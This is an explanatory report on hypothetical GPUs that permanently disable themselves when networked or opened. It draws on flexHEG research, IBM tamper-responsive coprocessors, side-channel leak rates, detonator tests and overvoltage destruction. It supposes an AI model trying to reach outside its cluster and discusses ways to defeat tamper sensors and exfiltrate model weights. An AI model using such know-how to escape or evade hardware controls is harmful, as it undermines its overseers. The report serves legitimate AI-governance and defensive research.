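# Offline GPUs that disable themselves when connected to a network

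## The idea of an offline GPU that disables itself, and the terms it needs

An offline GPU that disables itself is a hypothetical AI chip that would work only on a machine with no network connection. If the chip detected a connection, or an attempt to open its case, it would permanently stop computing. No company appears to sell such a device, and no one seems to have published a complete design.

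Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made to draw video games, but they also suit the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. An *accelerator* is a GPU or other chip for that arithmetic, together with its memory and the board it sits on. It needs an ordinary computer, the *host*, to feed it data and instructions. The host normally has the network connection, so a chip that must react to a network has to detect a connection that is usually in another machine.

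### Five parts in a chain

The device needs a sensor for connections, a sensor for tampering, a rule for when their readings justify disabling the chip, a means of disabling it, and a power source that keeps these running when external power is cut. An attacker can defeat the device by breaking any one of these.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) comes nearest to a blueprint. It proposes sealing each accelerator in a *secure enclosure*, a barrier that detects attempts to get in, along with a small separate processor that reads everything passing in and out. The design has a different purpose, which is to let rival governments trust each other's chips to follow agreed rules about AI, but it has four of the five parts and lacks only a sensor for forbidden connections.

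The mechanism that detects violations and shuts down the GPU would define the product. A *missed trigger* is a forbidden connection or tampering that causes no shutdown. If the mechanism overlooks a cable, for example, the buyer has an ordinary GPU in an expensive box. A *false trigger* is a shutdown without a violation, which happens when the mechanism reacts to something harmless and leaves the buyer with an unusable GPU.

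The tamper sensor protects the connection sensor. Without it, an owner could open the case, cut the wire that signals a connection, and go online without disabling the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest, among other options, surrounding the electronics with a conducting mesh and measuring its electrical resistance, which changes when the mesh is broken. A device is *tamper-responsive* if it detects an intrusion and acts at once, and *tamper-evident* if opening it leaves a mark that an inspector can find later. A chip that disables itself has to be tamper-responsive. Tamper-evident hardware is probably simpler and quicker to build, as Petrie and colleagues point out, but it helps only where someone can inspect the chips and stopping misuse can wait until the inspection.

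The decision rule has to trade missed intrusions against false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip has three sensors, each of which misses one real intrusion in ten and raises a false alarm in 1% of chips over a year. If any one sensor can disable the chip, an intruder gets past all three only once in a thousand attempts, but about 3% of honest owners lose a chip every year. If two sensors have to agree, honest losses fall to 0.03% or less, but the intruder succeeds nearly 3% of the time. Real sensors would do worse because they don't fail independently. One hot afternoon can disturb all three, and a trick that defeats one may defeat the others. Petrie and colleagues suggest scattered sensors that can each trigger the response alone, but they also raise the possibility of three processors that settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote.

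*Disablement* means making the chip permanently unable to compute. It differs from *zeroization*, which erases the keys and secrets a device holds but leaves its circuits intact. Zeroization is enough for a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-responsive computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally, because a thief would want the keys. It isn't enough for a GPU, since the thief would want the circuits themselves. One option Petrie and colleagues describe is to spread thousands or millions of write-once memory bits through the chip and design components, such as the multiplication circuits, to stop working once those bits change. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy to change them. It is unclear whether someone with the right equipment could reverse the change cheaply on many chips. If they could, disablement would do little to stop them from using the chips,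 even if the tampering was detected.

The sensors also need power when the card is unplugged. Otherwise, an attacker could unplug the card, open it undetected, and plug it back in. Petrie and colleagues propose running the sensors on a battery and treating the loss of battery power as tampering. This prevents that attack, but a flat battery would also disable an untouched chip in a warehouse.

### What counts as a network connection

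An *air gap* is the absence of any network path, wired or wireless, between a system and everything outside a stated boundary. The boundary matters as much as the gap. For a single accelerator, any of these might count as a connection:

- a network cable, in the host or in the accelerator's own board
- a radio, such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a cellular modem
- a management port, the separate socket through which administrators restart or repair a server from a distance, often live even when the main machine is off
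- a link to another accelerator, since AI chips commonly work in groups over dedicated high-speed cables
- a host that is itself online, even though the accelerator has no network hardware at all

An accelerator has to exchange data with its host to do any work, so a rule cannot ban all communication. It has to restrict where the data can end up, which the chip cannot easily determine. Some researchers therefore put the boundary further from the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) places the check at the uplink that connects a whole cluster to the outside, rather than at each accelerator. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, considers boundaries around a rack, a group of racks (a pod) and the entire building. Smaller boundaries contain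 less computing power that can communicate unmonitored, but they cost more.

The same survey shows how broadly "connection" can be defined. Data can leave a machine as radio emissions, sound, or vibration in metal, through the power cable or the cooling water, or on a flash drive that someone carries away. Radio emissions from ordinary computer memory have carried 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete. Software has sent 1,000 bits per second down a power line with no added hardware. No sensor on a GPU board will detect the flash drive, and it is hard to imagine one that would detect all the other channels.

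MIRI responds by giving up on zero. The survey treats an air gap as a limit on the leak rate, and the limit comes from a standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the highest possible rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal's strength divided by the noise's. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, a defender must keep the hidden signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Shielding weakens the signal and deliberate jamming raises the noise, so this target is more feasible than it sounds. MIRI's survey estimates that the parts for such defences would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster, but that estimate comes from a three-week study and assumes a guarded building.

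Whether a leak matters depends on what someone wants to move. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Copying it out would take more than three years at 5,000 bits per second, about 65 days at the 100,000 bits per second of the concrete-wall experiment, and less than a minute over an ordinary 10-gigabit network cable. The obvious connections are by far the most dangerous, so even a simple sensor could be useful. But if the chip waits two minutes to be certain of a connection before disabling itself, the whole model could already have been copied over such a cable.

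### Four parties, four designs

People who imagine this device tend not to specify whom it is meant to stop. There are at least four possible targets, and a design that suits one can be useless or absurd for another.

A careless operator might plug in the wrong cable or leave the Wi-Fi on after an update. This person isn't trying to defeat the safeguard, so the device can rely on what the host reports about its own network and needs no tamper protection. Permanent destruction also makes little sense in this case, because a chip that locked itself until a supervisor reset it would prevent the same accident without an expensive replacement.

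The connection sensor offers almost no protection against theft, because a thief can go on using the GPU offline. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) lists theft and unauthorized use among the dangers of placing powerful chips where there is little oversight. It proposes a *dead-man's switch*, a mechanism that stops a device unless it keeps receiving permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) offers another remedy, a chip that accurately reports its own location, but a strictly offline chip has no channel for sending that report.

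The dishonest owner is the opponent who justifies the full chain. This owner has the chip legally, has unlimited time alone with it, and can buy more to practise on. An owner of ten thousand accelerators can ruin fifty while learning how to defeat the protections on the rest. Petrie and colleagues judge the best existing enclosures very difficult to get around, and say it is unclear whether a nation-state could do it, or at what cost per device. MIRI's survey assumes an easier opponent, a "covert adversary" who has agreed to monitoring and will cheat only where the risk of discovery is low. Random inspection can do much to deter such an owner. If a fraction p of the devices has a flaw that inspectors would recognise, and they examine n devices at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 5% of the chips altered, sixty inspections give about a 95% chance. Where such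 inspections are possible, tamper-evident seals may be enough, and self-destruction becomes optional.

The last candidate is software running on the chip, including an AI model that tries to reach the outside. Software cannot drill through a case, so the enclosure matters much less than ensuring that no program can switch off the sensor or rewrite the decision rule. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton thesis (Forzani, 2026), describes a roughly similar module. It slows or disables a GPU when a trusted outside monitor sends it a short authenticated message, and it has no software interface that could be used to bypass it. The trigger is the monitor's judgement, not a network connection. According to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, has also asked for real-time kill switches in AI clusters, along with measurements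 that would reveal abnormal behaviour.

If software can open a connection, and a connection destroys the chip, then hostile software can destroy the chip at any time. Petrie and colleagues address this concern in their requirements, asking that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response maliciously at scale.

### Why anyone would want one

The clearest motive for the idea comes from an argument about a different device. In 2023 a participant in an online forum on AI risk proposed that GPUs for machine learning should brick themselves unless they regularly received an authenticated "green light" from a regulator. A critic objected that this would brick any large scientific computer or AI system that has to stay behind an air gap, for instance because it handles sensitive personal data, trade secrets or classified material. The critic added that whoever controlled the green light could shut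 down any critical infrastructure that ran on large GPU installations.

The air-gap objection has a fairly good answer, given in the forum: the chip needs only a signed token, which someone can carry in by hand. The proposer also allowed that systems unable to accept even this might deserve "a separate regulatory path". One conceivable form of that path is a chip restricted to offline use. The regulator would give up the power to renew or withhold permission, and in exchange the buyer would accept hardware that cannot go online. This is an inference from the debate, and nobody in the forum proposed it. Hand-carried tokens weaken the case for it because they leave fewer buyers in need of an exemption. But they don't address the critic's other complaint, that whoever signs the tokens can stop signing them. A hospital or a defence ministry might well prefer a chip that doesn't need anyone's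 continued approval.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, objects to kill switches on related grounds. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company rejects controls that could remotely disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. A purely local trigger would avoid part of that objection because no remote party would control it, but anyone who could fake a network connection could still disable the GPU.

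Self-disabling GPUs might also be useful for arms-control-style inspection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. Hardware that both sides could trust to be offline would help with that. But the plan already requires guards, access controls and inspection, and it does not rely on tamper-evident seals or signing keys as the only defence, so a self-disabling chip might not add much.

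An offline chip can still be used to cause harm, because an isolated machine can train a model or run a dangerous one, and a person can carry the results out. How much the restriction achieves depends heavily on whether it also forbids links between accelerators. If it does, each chip works alone and can't be used to train a leading model, which takes a great many chips working together. If it doesn't, a large offline cluster can do most of what an online one can, except serve users over a network.

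### Where the idea stands

The most detailed recent plan for regulating AI chips is "Plan A", from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the plan's rules for chips. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspections. Chips in data centres would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either government halt them at any time, with "cruder kill switches" as a stopgap until the technology was ready. Neither the essay nor the project's own announcement mentions a GPU that disables itself when it goes online.

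Other proposals also work by command or by permission. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would not run without a valid operating licence. Forum writers have imagined GPUs that destroy themselves if tampered with, but those chips need web access to run, which is the reverse of the idea here. In American politics, even supporters of chip controls distance themselves from the term "kill switch". CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill that would make companies verify where their advanced chips are, stresses that nobody may read the bill as requiring one.

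The closest published work is Petrie and colleagues' enclosure, which is missing a sensor. Practical evidence has to come from devices, experiments and accidents that each share one feature with the imagined chip. Of these features, reacting when someone opens the hardware has the longest record.

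## IBM's secure coprocessors: hardware that disables itself when opened

IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are hardware security modules on plug-in cards. A bank can put one in a server to process payments without exposing its keys to the rest of the machine. If someone drills into the card, it erases its keys in under a millisecond and never works again. The product line goes back at least to the 4758, for which Cryptsoft lists a certificate from November 1999. That is about 27 years of experience with tamper response, which is one part of what an offline GPU would need.

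### How the card reacts

IBM (2021) sets out the reaction in a public security policy for its 4769 card:

1. A conducting mesh surrounds the electronics. A drill or probe that gets through it either breaks a conductor or connects two that should be separate.
2. A tamper controller, which keeps working on battery power when the card is unplugged, detects the break or the short circuit.
3. The controller erases a small memory chip that holds the card's most valuable secrets.
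4. The next time the card starts, its startup code finds no secrets and never finishes.

The erasure is fast because there is little to erase. The newer 4770 stores the private keys that prove the card is genuine in ordinary flash memory, in encrypted form (IBM, 2023). Only the key that decrypts them is in the fast-erasing chip, and a key of that type is at most 32 bytes long. Erasing it makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, regardless of size. An accelerator could protect a 70-gigabyte model in the same way.

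The mesh can't detect every attack. Extreme temperatures and voltages can make electronics misbehave, possibly including the circuits that erase the keys, so the card also measures temperature and voltage. If either goes outside its normal range, the card stops until conditions return to normal but keeps its keys, and it erases them only if the reading passes a second, more extreme limit.

| What the card measures | Card pauses | Card erases its keys for good |
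|---|---|---|
| Temperature | below 0 °C or above 83 °C | below −38 °C or above 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply | below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | above 6.28 V |
| 3.3-volt supply | no such limit | above 4.2 V |
| Battery | warning only, when low | below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
| Mesh | no such limit | any break or short circuit |

A temperature that changes too fast also counts as tampering, as does an attempt to reconfigure the tamper controller's software. The temperature limits have tolerances of two or three degrees, so one card might erase its keys at 88 °C and another at 92 °C. The 4770 has the same limits, and testers checked the hardness of its casing at −42 °C and 93 °C, one degree beyond the widest limits. Presumably they wanted to confirm that nobody can soften the casing or make it brittle without first triggering the erasure.

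The offline GPU could similarly use two limits, pausing at the first sign of a connection and disabling itself only after further evidence. It could then stop sending data immediately without destroying itself over a momentary glitch. The pause would not protect a copy of the model on the host's disk, because the host would keep running.

### The battery, and two other triggers

The battery is the part most likely to cause problems for an honest owner. A healthy battery supplies about 3 volts. The card gives a warning when the battery runs low, and IBM advises owners to check for the warning as often as possible and to replace the battery as soon as they can. Below 2.4 volts, the card treats the battery as dead, erases its keys and locks up permanently. Removing the battery without connecting a substitute should have the same effect, since the voltage drops to zero.

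Petrie and colleagues proposed the same rule for accelerators, and it poses the same risk to a unit forgotten in storage. IBM's customers can accept that risk because the 4770 lets them keep encrypted copies of their keys elsewhere. If they have also backed up the key that decrypts those copies, they lose the card but keep their keys. An accelerator's owner can't make such a backup, because the value is in the chip itself.

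The only connection IBM's card monitors is its physical connection to the host. If someone removes the card, a sensor records the removal and the card reports a warning, but IBM leaves the response to the application software. None of the listed triggers involves a network. The 4769 has a USB port that could carry network traffic, although IBM's current firmware doesn't use it. The cards therefore provide evidence about tampering but almost none about detecting a network connection.

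A signed command can also make the 4769 disable itself by triggering its tamper response, even if nobody has tampered with the card. IBM has to help create each command, and each one is unique, so a single leaked command presumably couldn't disable every card. This partly meets the requirement that nobody can maliciously trigger the response at scale. But the mechanism also gives IBM a power over its customers' hardware that looks a lot like the kill switches NVIDIA opposes.

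In all these cases the card's circuits survive. IBM's design is zeroization followed by a lockout, in which the processors still work but the startup code can't continue without the erased secrets. A GPU that relied on the same lockout would stay disabled only until someone found a way to start it without the original code, so an offline GPU also needs a way to damage the chip itself.

### What a Level 4 certificate shows

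IBM's cards have certificates under FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys. In the 4769's installation manual, IBM (2021) describes Level 4, the highest of the four security levels, as a standard for detecting and responding to physical intrusion and to conditions such as abnormal voltage and temperature. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues the certificates after an outside laboratory tests the device. UL Verification Services tested the 4769, according to NIST's *Certificate #4079* (2021).

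A certificate like this is good evidence that the mesh, sensors and erasure work as described, but it has several limits that matter here.

One limitation is that the 4769's certificate covers only the hardware and the lowest layers of its firmware. A card that runs the operating system and applications no longer counts as the certified module unless that software has its own certificate. IBM later got a certificate for the 4770 that includes these upper layers. Certifying the software would be much harder for an offline GPU, because its certified part would sit next to a large body of driver software that is updated often.

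The certificate also leaves out some kinds of attack, such as working out secrets from a device's power consumption. NIST marks the section for threats outside the standard's main tests, "mitigation of other attacks," as not applicable for the 4769.

The programme also doesn't cover reliability. The US and Canadian agencies behind it have stated that they do no reliability testing and give no warranty. A Level 4 certificate therefore doesn't show how often a device erases itself needlessly, which is what a buyer of a self-disabling GPU would most want to know.

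It also does not settle whether a government could get in. In *Part II* of a three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) found no public report of anyone breaking the current Level 4 devices. They mention in a footnote that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor, but don't say whether the attack went through the enclosure or the software. They conclude that nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. This is more pessimistic than the 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues, which left open whether a state could do it at all.

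Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at Level 4, all from IBM and a company called Private Machines, but that count is out of date. IBM's cards qualified under FIPS 140-2, which FIPS 140-3 has since replaced, and certificates under the old version have been expiring. NIST has moved the 4769's certificate to its historical list, and NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for the 4770, had an expiry date of 21 September 2026. As of 4 December 2026, NIST's active list included no IBM coprocessor among the devices validated since late 2024. It did include Private Machines' ENFORCER R2, which NIST validated on 9 November. The list doesn't give levels, but the R2 may well have a Level 4 enclosure, since its predecessor had one, according to NIST's *Certificate #3932*. The present number of Level 4 devices is uncertain and could easily be below four. Certificates expire on a set date, so an expired one doesn't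 mean that anyone has found a flaw in IBM's cards.

The same list includes a leading AI accelerator, Nvidia's H100 GPU, which received a FIPS 140 certificate from NIST in July 2026. The certificate doesn't put the H100 in the same class as IBM's cards, because the standard's lower levels don't require a tamper-responsive enclosure. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing feature, which shields data on the GPU from the host, would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

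### An enclosure that generates its own key

An enclosure that doesn't need a battery would be useful, since a dead battery can ruin a device that no one has tampered with. Petrie and Aarne describe an option based on a *physically unclonable function* (PUF), a component that derives a secret key from small manufacturing differences unique to each device. PUFs usually measure memory cells, but in an enclosure the PUF would measure the electrical properties of a mesh embedded in the wall.

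Every time the device needs the key, it measures the mesh and computes the key from the measurements. The key isn't stored anywhere when the power is off, so a thief can't read it and the device doesn't need a battery to protect it. A hole in the wall changes the mesh, which makes the measurements wrong, so no one can recover the key.

Generating the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. Someone who broke in while the device was running could do a lot in those seconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining the PUF with active sensors. The sensors would probably need power only while the device was on, so the combination might still work without a battery.

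The key also has to be somewhere in the electronics while the device is using it, and a well-equipped laboratory might be able to read it there. One possible defence is to lay out the wiring so that nobody can reach the parts holding the key without destroying the mesh.

Losing a key disables a GPU only if the chip can't run without data that the key decrypts. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the accelerator's firmware, or the finely adjusted settings it needs to work. But an attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every chip they owned, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. Settings that differed from chip to chip would be safer, at least until someone obtained the procedure for producing them. A key-generating enclosure therefore seems poorly suited to disabling a GPU, though well suited to protecting the model that runs on it.

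### Getting the heat out

An IBM card draws its power from its slot, which supplies at most 75 watts. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, at least 16 times as much as the IBM card. All of that heat has to cross the barrier that keeps attackers out.

The barrier could go between the chip and its cooler. In that case it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across a flat layer is:

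ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

Here P is the heat in watts, t the layer's thickness in metres, k its thermal conductivity in watts per metre per degree, and A its area in square metres. Suppose a film a tenth of a millimetre thick covers a chip of 16 square centimetres. If the film is ordinary plastic, with a conductivity of about 0.2, conducting 1,200 watts through it requires a temperature difference of 375 °C, which no chip would survive. At 75 watts the difference is only about 23 °C. A special heat-conducting material with a conductivity of 5 would reduce the difference at 1,200 watts to 15 °C. So a barrier is possible for a 1,200-watt chip, but it can't be the ordinary plastic film that would do for a low-power card.

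The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure too and let the heat out further away. With air cooling, the enclosure wall would need holes. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio waves to detect any change in the foam's shape. Radio sensing is still at an early stage, and the prototype they cite has been tested only against metal probes. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or the liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside and transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary. The closed loop looks the most secure because no opening leads to the chip, but any pump inside it would be another part that nobody could repair.

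IBM's temperature limits wouldn't work for a GPU either, because a busy GPU can get about as hot as the 83 °C at which the 4769 pauses. The designer would have to set the limits higher or put the sensors somewhere cooler, and both choices would let an attacker heat the hardware a little more before it reacts.

### Chip, tray or rack

Petrie and Aarne leave open whether a secure enclosure would surround one chip, one board, a tray of accelerators, a rack, or, in the extreme case, a whole data centre.

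An enclosure around the chip alone has the smallest surface to defend. The manufacturer can add it early, before anyone can divert the chip, and getting through it would probably take advanced laboratory equipment. But data would leave the protected area whenever the chip used outside memory or another accelerator, so the chip would ideally encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the share of an H100's computing power that encryption would take by multiplying the data rate by about 75 operations per byte and dividing by the 1.98 quadrillion simple operations it can do each second. Encrypting all traffic to its main memory, at 3 terabytes per second, would take about 11%. Encrypting its links to other accelerators, at 900 gigabytes per second, would take about 3%. Dedicated circuits might encrypt the data more efficiently.

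Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator, and racks come in standard sizes. There is some precedent for enclosures larger than a card. In HashiCorp's product listing *Private Machines*, the vendor says its ENFORCER SRX1 is a complete server certified at Level 4. However, a server that guards keys may produce far less heat than a tray of accelerators.

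A larger boundary also gives an attacker more surface to search for a flaw, and a single successful breach exposes every accelerator inside. A false trigger does more damage too, because it disables all of them at once.

Broken parts also can't be repaired or replaced, because security requires that nobody be able to open an enclosure once it has been closed. If 2% of accelerators failed each year (an invented rate), a tray of four would have about an 8% chance of losing at least one in a year, and a rack of 72 would have about a 77% chance.

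Racks could include spare accelerators to replace those that stop working. With four spares added to the 72, and the same invented rate, about 98% of racks would still have 72 working accelerators after one year, but only about 29% would after four years. The usefulness of spares also depends on how the machine is wired. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work fairly well in a rack such as Nvidia's NVL72, where the accelerators communicate through central switches. Spares would be harder to use in a grid like the one that connects Google's AI chips, where one dead device disrupts the routes around it.

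A single accelerator sold for offline use would avoid much of this. A board-sized enclosure needs no spares, and the owner loses only one board if it fails. But it leaves out the host, which is usually the part that goes online. A tray-sized enclosure could hold both the host and the accelerators. The tamper sensors would then protect the network ports too, and the device could check those ports directly instead of trusting an outside computer's reports. For an offline GPU, that might be worth the extra difficulty with heat and repairs.

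### How far off an enclosed accelerator is

Petrie and Aarne set demanding targets for flexHEG. The added hardware should ordinarily raise costs by perhaps 1–2%, or 5% where regulation requires it. It should also work with standard racks and cooling, rarely raise false alarms, and be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, and that older chips might take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering at the frontier. A niche offline GPU wouldn't have to replace older chips, so only the first delay would apply. An enclosure added to existing boards could be ready sooner, but it would probably be easier to separate from the chip than built-in protection.

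In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (April 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Verification with flexHEG and off-switches built into chips both received "requires R&D", which means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. That seems about right for an enclosed accelerator, even though some of the parts are much further along. IBM has sold coprocessors with the mesh, sensors and erasure for decades, and Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator through its power consumption. But no one appears to have shown a Level 4 enclosure around a chip that gives off 1,200 watts. The workshop report *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also lists robust protection against tampering as an open challenge.

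Ansari doubts that the enclosure has to be unbreakable. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but repeating the work on thousands would cost too much to be plausible. A flaw secretly added at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect a whole production run. Ansari therefore recommends tamper-evident hardware backed by inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and rates physical inspection as deployable now.

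That standard suits a treaty, where both sides expect inspectors. A GPU sold to a private buyer whom nobody inspects would have to stop the misuse by itself.

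## The 2025 tests that destroyed GPUs with detonators

In August 2025 Mehmet Sencan, a hardware developer, reported on eight tests that set off explosives against GPU hardware. Four destroyed or shattered the chip. These eight appear to be the only published tests of blowing up an AI accelerator. They are relevant here because IBM's cards have no way to damage the chip itself.

Sencan presented the tests at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference. His speaker page, BSides Las Vegas' *Mehmet Sencan* (2025), lists a 20-minute slot on 5 August. The written version, BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), gives two purposes. One is to stop a spy with unlimited time from extracting keys, data or chip designs from stolen hardware. The other is to protect chips in transit. The manufacturer could pack each chip with a tamper sensor and a detonator,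 which would destroy the chip if someone intercepted the parcel and opened it. Sencan also presents the method as a possible component of flexHEG. He chose commercial detonators because they are mass-produced, cost about $9 each and have a long record in the oil industry, while more refined alternatives need custom manufacturing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation paid for the work. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a $4.1 million funding round for flexHEG research, with $2.7 million coming from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists grants to organisations, and none of the grants' labels mention these tests, so the cost of the experiments isn't public.

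### Eight tests, four destroyed chips

The test GPU was Nvidia's P100, a data-centre accelerator from 2016. Licensed specialists handled the explosives under permits. Six tests used detonators alone and two used other explosives.

| Test | Explosive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detonator | Chip dislodged |
| 2 | Detonator | Chip intact |
| 3 | Detonator | Chip pulverized |
| 4 | Other | GPU destroyed |
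| 5 | Other | Chip dislodged and shattered |
| 6 | Detonator | Unclear or ineffective |
| 7 | Detonator | No destruction |
| 8 | Detonator | Chip pulverized |

The results are weaker than Sencan's conclusion that the detonators were "capable of reliably destroying critical GPU components". Only two of the six detonator tests destroyed the chip, and the other two successful tests used explosives he isn't proposing to use. A specialist might also be able to reuse a dislodged chip by mounting it on a new board, and Sencan doesn't report whether the chip from the first test still worked.

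He ran these tests to find an arrangement that worked, so failures along the way don't count against the one he settled on. But that arrangement seems to match only one of the eight tests, and one success is very little evidence of reliability. If a device works with probability r, the chance that it works n times in a row is rⁿ. To be 95% confident that r is at least 90%, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. If r must be at least 99%, the tester needs 299.

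The tests also covered only the last step of the chain. A person set off each explosion, without a tamper sensor or network sensor. Sencan leaves the link to tamper detection for future work and doesn't discuss network detection. Nobody tried the device in a running server.

Nobody measured how often a detonator would go off by accident, or whether it would still work after years next to a hot chip. Sencan relies instead on the industry's record, including the detonators' tolerance of stray electrical currents and their use in deep wells. That record is evidence, but a detonator in a well presumably has to survive a much shorter time than one in a server.

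The P100 is also a poor stand-in for a current accelerator. Nvidia's B200 has two large processor dies in one package, and the device would have to break both.

### Permits, shipping and people nearby

Sencan concedes most of the practical problems. An organisation using the device would need permits to store and handle detonators, trained staff, safety rules for installation and repair, and a procedure for disposing of old hardware. The finished product would have to pass transport tests and have a casing that contains the blast even during deliberate tampering. That casing doesn't exist yet. He hopes that a certified, self-contained unit could eventually ship without a special licence. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his description of the method as "suitable for immediate deployment".

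The danger is greater for an offline GPU than for a locked box in a warehouse because the device is supposed to react when someone opens the case or connects a cable. At that moment the person has their hands in the machine, and often they will be a technician who made a mistake.

False triggers also matter more with explosives. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the workshop report, warns that even a small rate of false alerts per chip would cause real trouble in a cluster of thousands. If, for illustration, one accelerator in a thousand had a false trigger each year, a data centre with 10,000 of them would lose about ten a year. Disabling them electrically would leave the operator with a repair bill, but using explosives would mean ten unplanned explosions a year in a building where people work.

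Hospitals and universities seem unlikely to buy GPUs fitted with detonators. A military might, since armed forces already have rules and staff for handling explosives.

### Breaking the chip without explosives

Petrie and Aarne describe three other ways to disable an accelerator permanently. None of them has a published test on a complete accelerator.

| Method | Speed | Evidence that the damage is permanent | Fits existing accelerators? | If external power is off |
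|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage pulse | No figure for an accelerator | Small circuits on test chips, and flash memory in commercial drives | Yes | Needs a charged capacitor |
| One-time memory cells | Depends on how many change at once | The cells are an established technology, but no accelerator uses them this way | No | Needs stored charge |
| Heat-producing layer | Under 10 milliseconds in a laboratory | One small silicon chip destroyed | Probably | Needs stored energy to start |

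The overvoltage method uses capacitors that charge while the accelerator is running. If the sensors detect tampering, the capacitors discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage those parts can't withstand. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it needs only simple additional circuits and no change to the main chip.

The best evidence comes from a much smaller target, a key-generating circuit called a physically unclonable function. A team from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell built one that can destroy itself. *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) explains that the circuit's transistors normally run at less than 1 volt, and the self-destruct raises that to 2.5. The higher voltage drives so much current through the narrowest wires that metal atoms move and leave gaps. It also breaks down the thin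 insulation inside the transistors, which causes short circuits. *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder) reports that the key is irreversibly corrupted. That work draws on test chips from 12-, 5- and 3-nanometre manufacturing processes. This range includes the generation used for today's accelerators, so the same physics should apply to them.

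Disabling a GPU with a pulse would be harder than ruining a key. Corrupting a few bits is enough to ruin a key, but a GPU can still work after losing a few circuits, and manufacturers routinely sell GPUs with defective sections switched off. The pulse would have to damage a part the chip can't work without.

It would also have to do so with little energy. A capacitor stores

E = ½ × C × V²

where E is the energy in joules, C the capacitance in farads and V the voltage. A capacitor of 10 millifarads charged to 12 volts holds 0.72 joules, which a B200 at full power uses in 0.6 milliseconds. Both kinds of damage also take time to build up, and a capacitor can't hold its voltage for long against a chip that draws so much current. A designer would therefore probably aim the pulse at small, essential circuits and leave the rest of the chip alone.

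Storage drives that destroy themselves with overvoltage are already on sale. In 2025 the Taiwanese company Team Group introduced a solid-state drive that burns out its own flash memory with high voltage when someone holds down a red button for more than ten seconds. The company's video shows smoke coming out of the drive, according to Tom's Hardware's *This new SSD will literally self destruct*. Scientific American's *Self-Destruct Button Toasts Solid-State Hard Drive* describes an earlier drive, from the Chinese company RunCore, that could burn out its memory cells with an electric pulse. These drives show that a company can sell self-destructing electronics to ordinary buyers as long as no explosives are involved. But they don't show that the method would work on a processor, and Team Group designed its circuit to leave the drive's controller chip unharmed.

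**One-time memory cells** are the write-once bits that Petrie and colleagues proposed spreading through the chip. Each is an *antifuse*, a connection that starts open and closes permanently when a high voltage is applied across it. This method is probably the hardest of the three to reverse, because an attacker would have to find and undo a great many microscopic changes. If each cell took 10 microseconds to change (an assumed figure), changing a million one after another would take ten seconds, and an attacker might cut the power before then. If the wiring allowed a thousand to change at once, the whole million would take 10 milliseconds. Only the chip's manufacturer can add these cells, and only to a new design.

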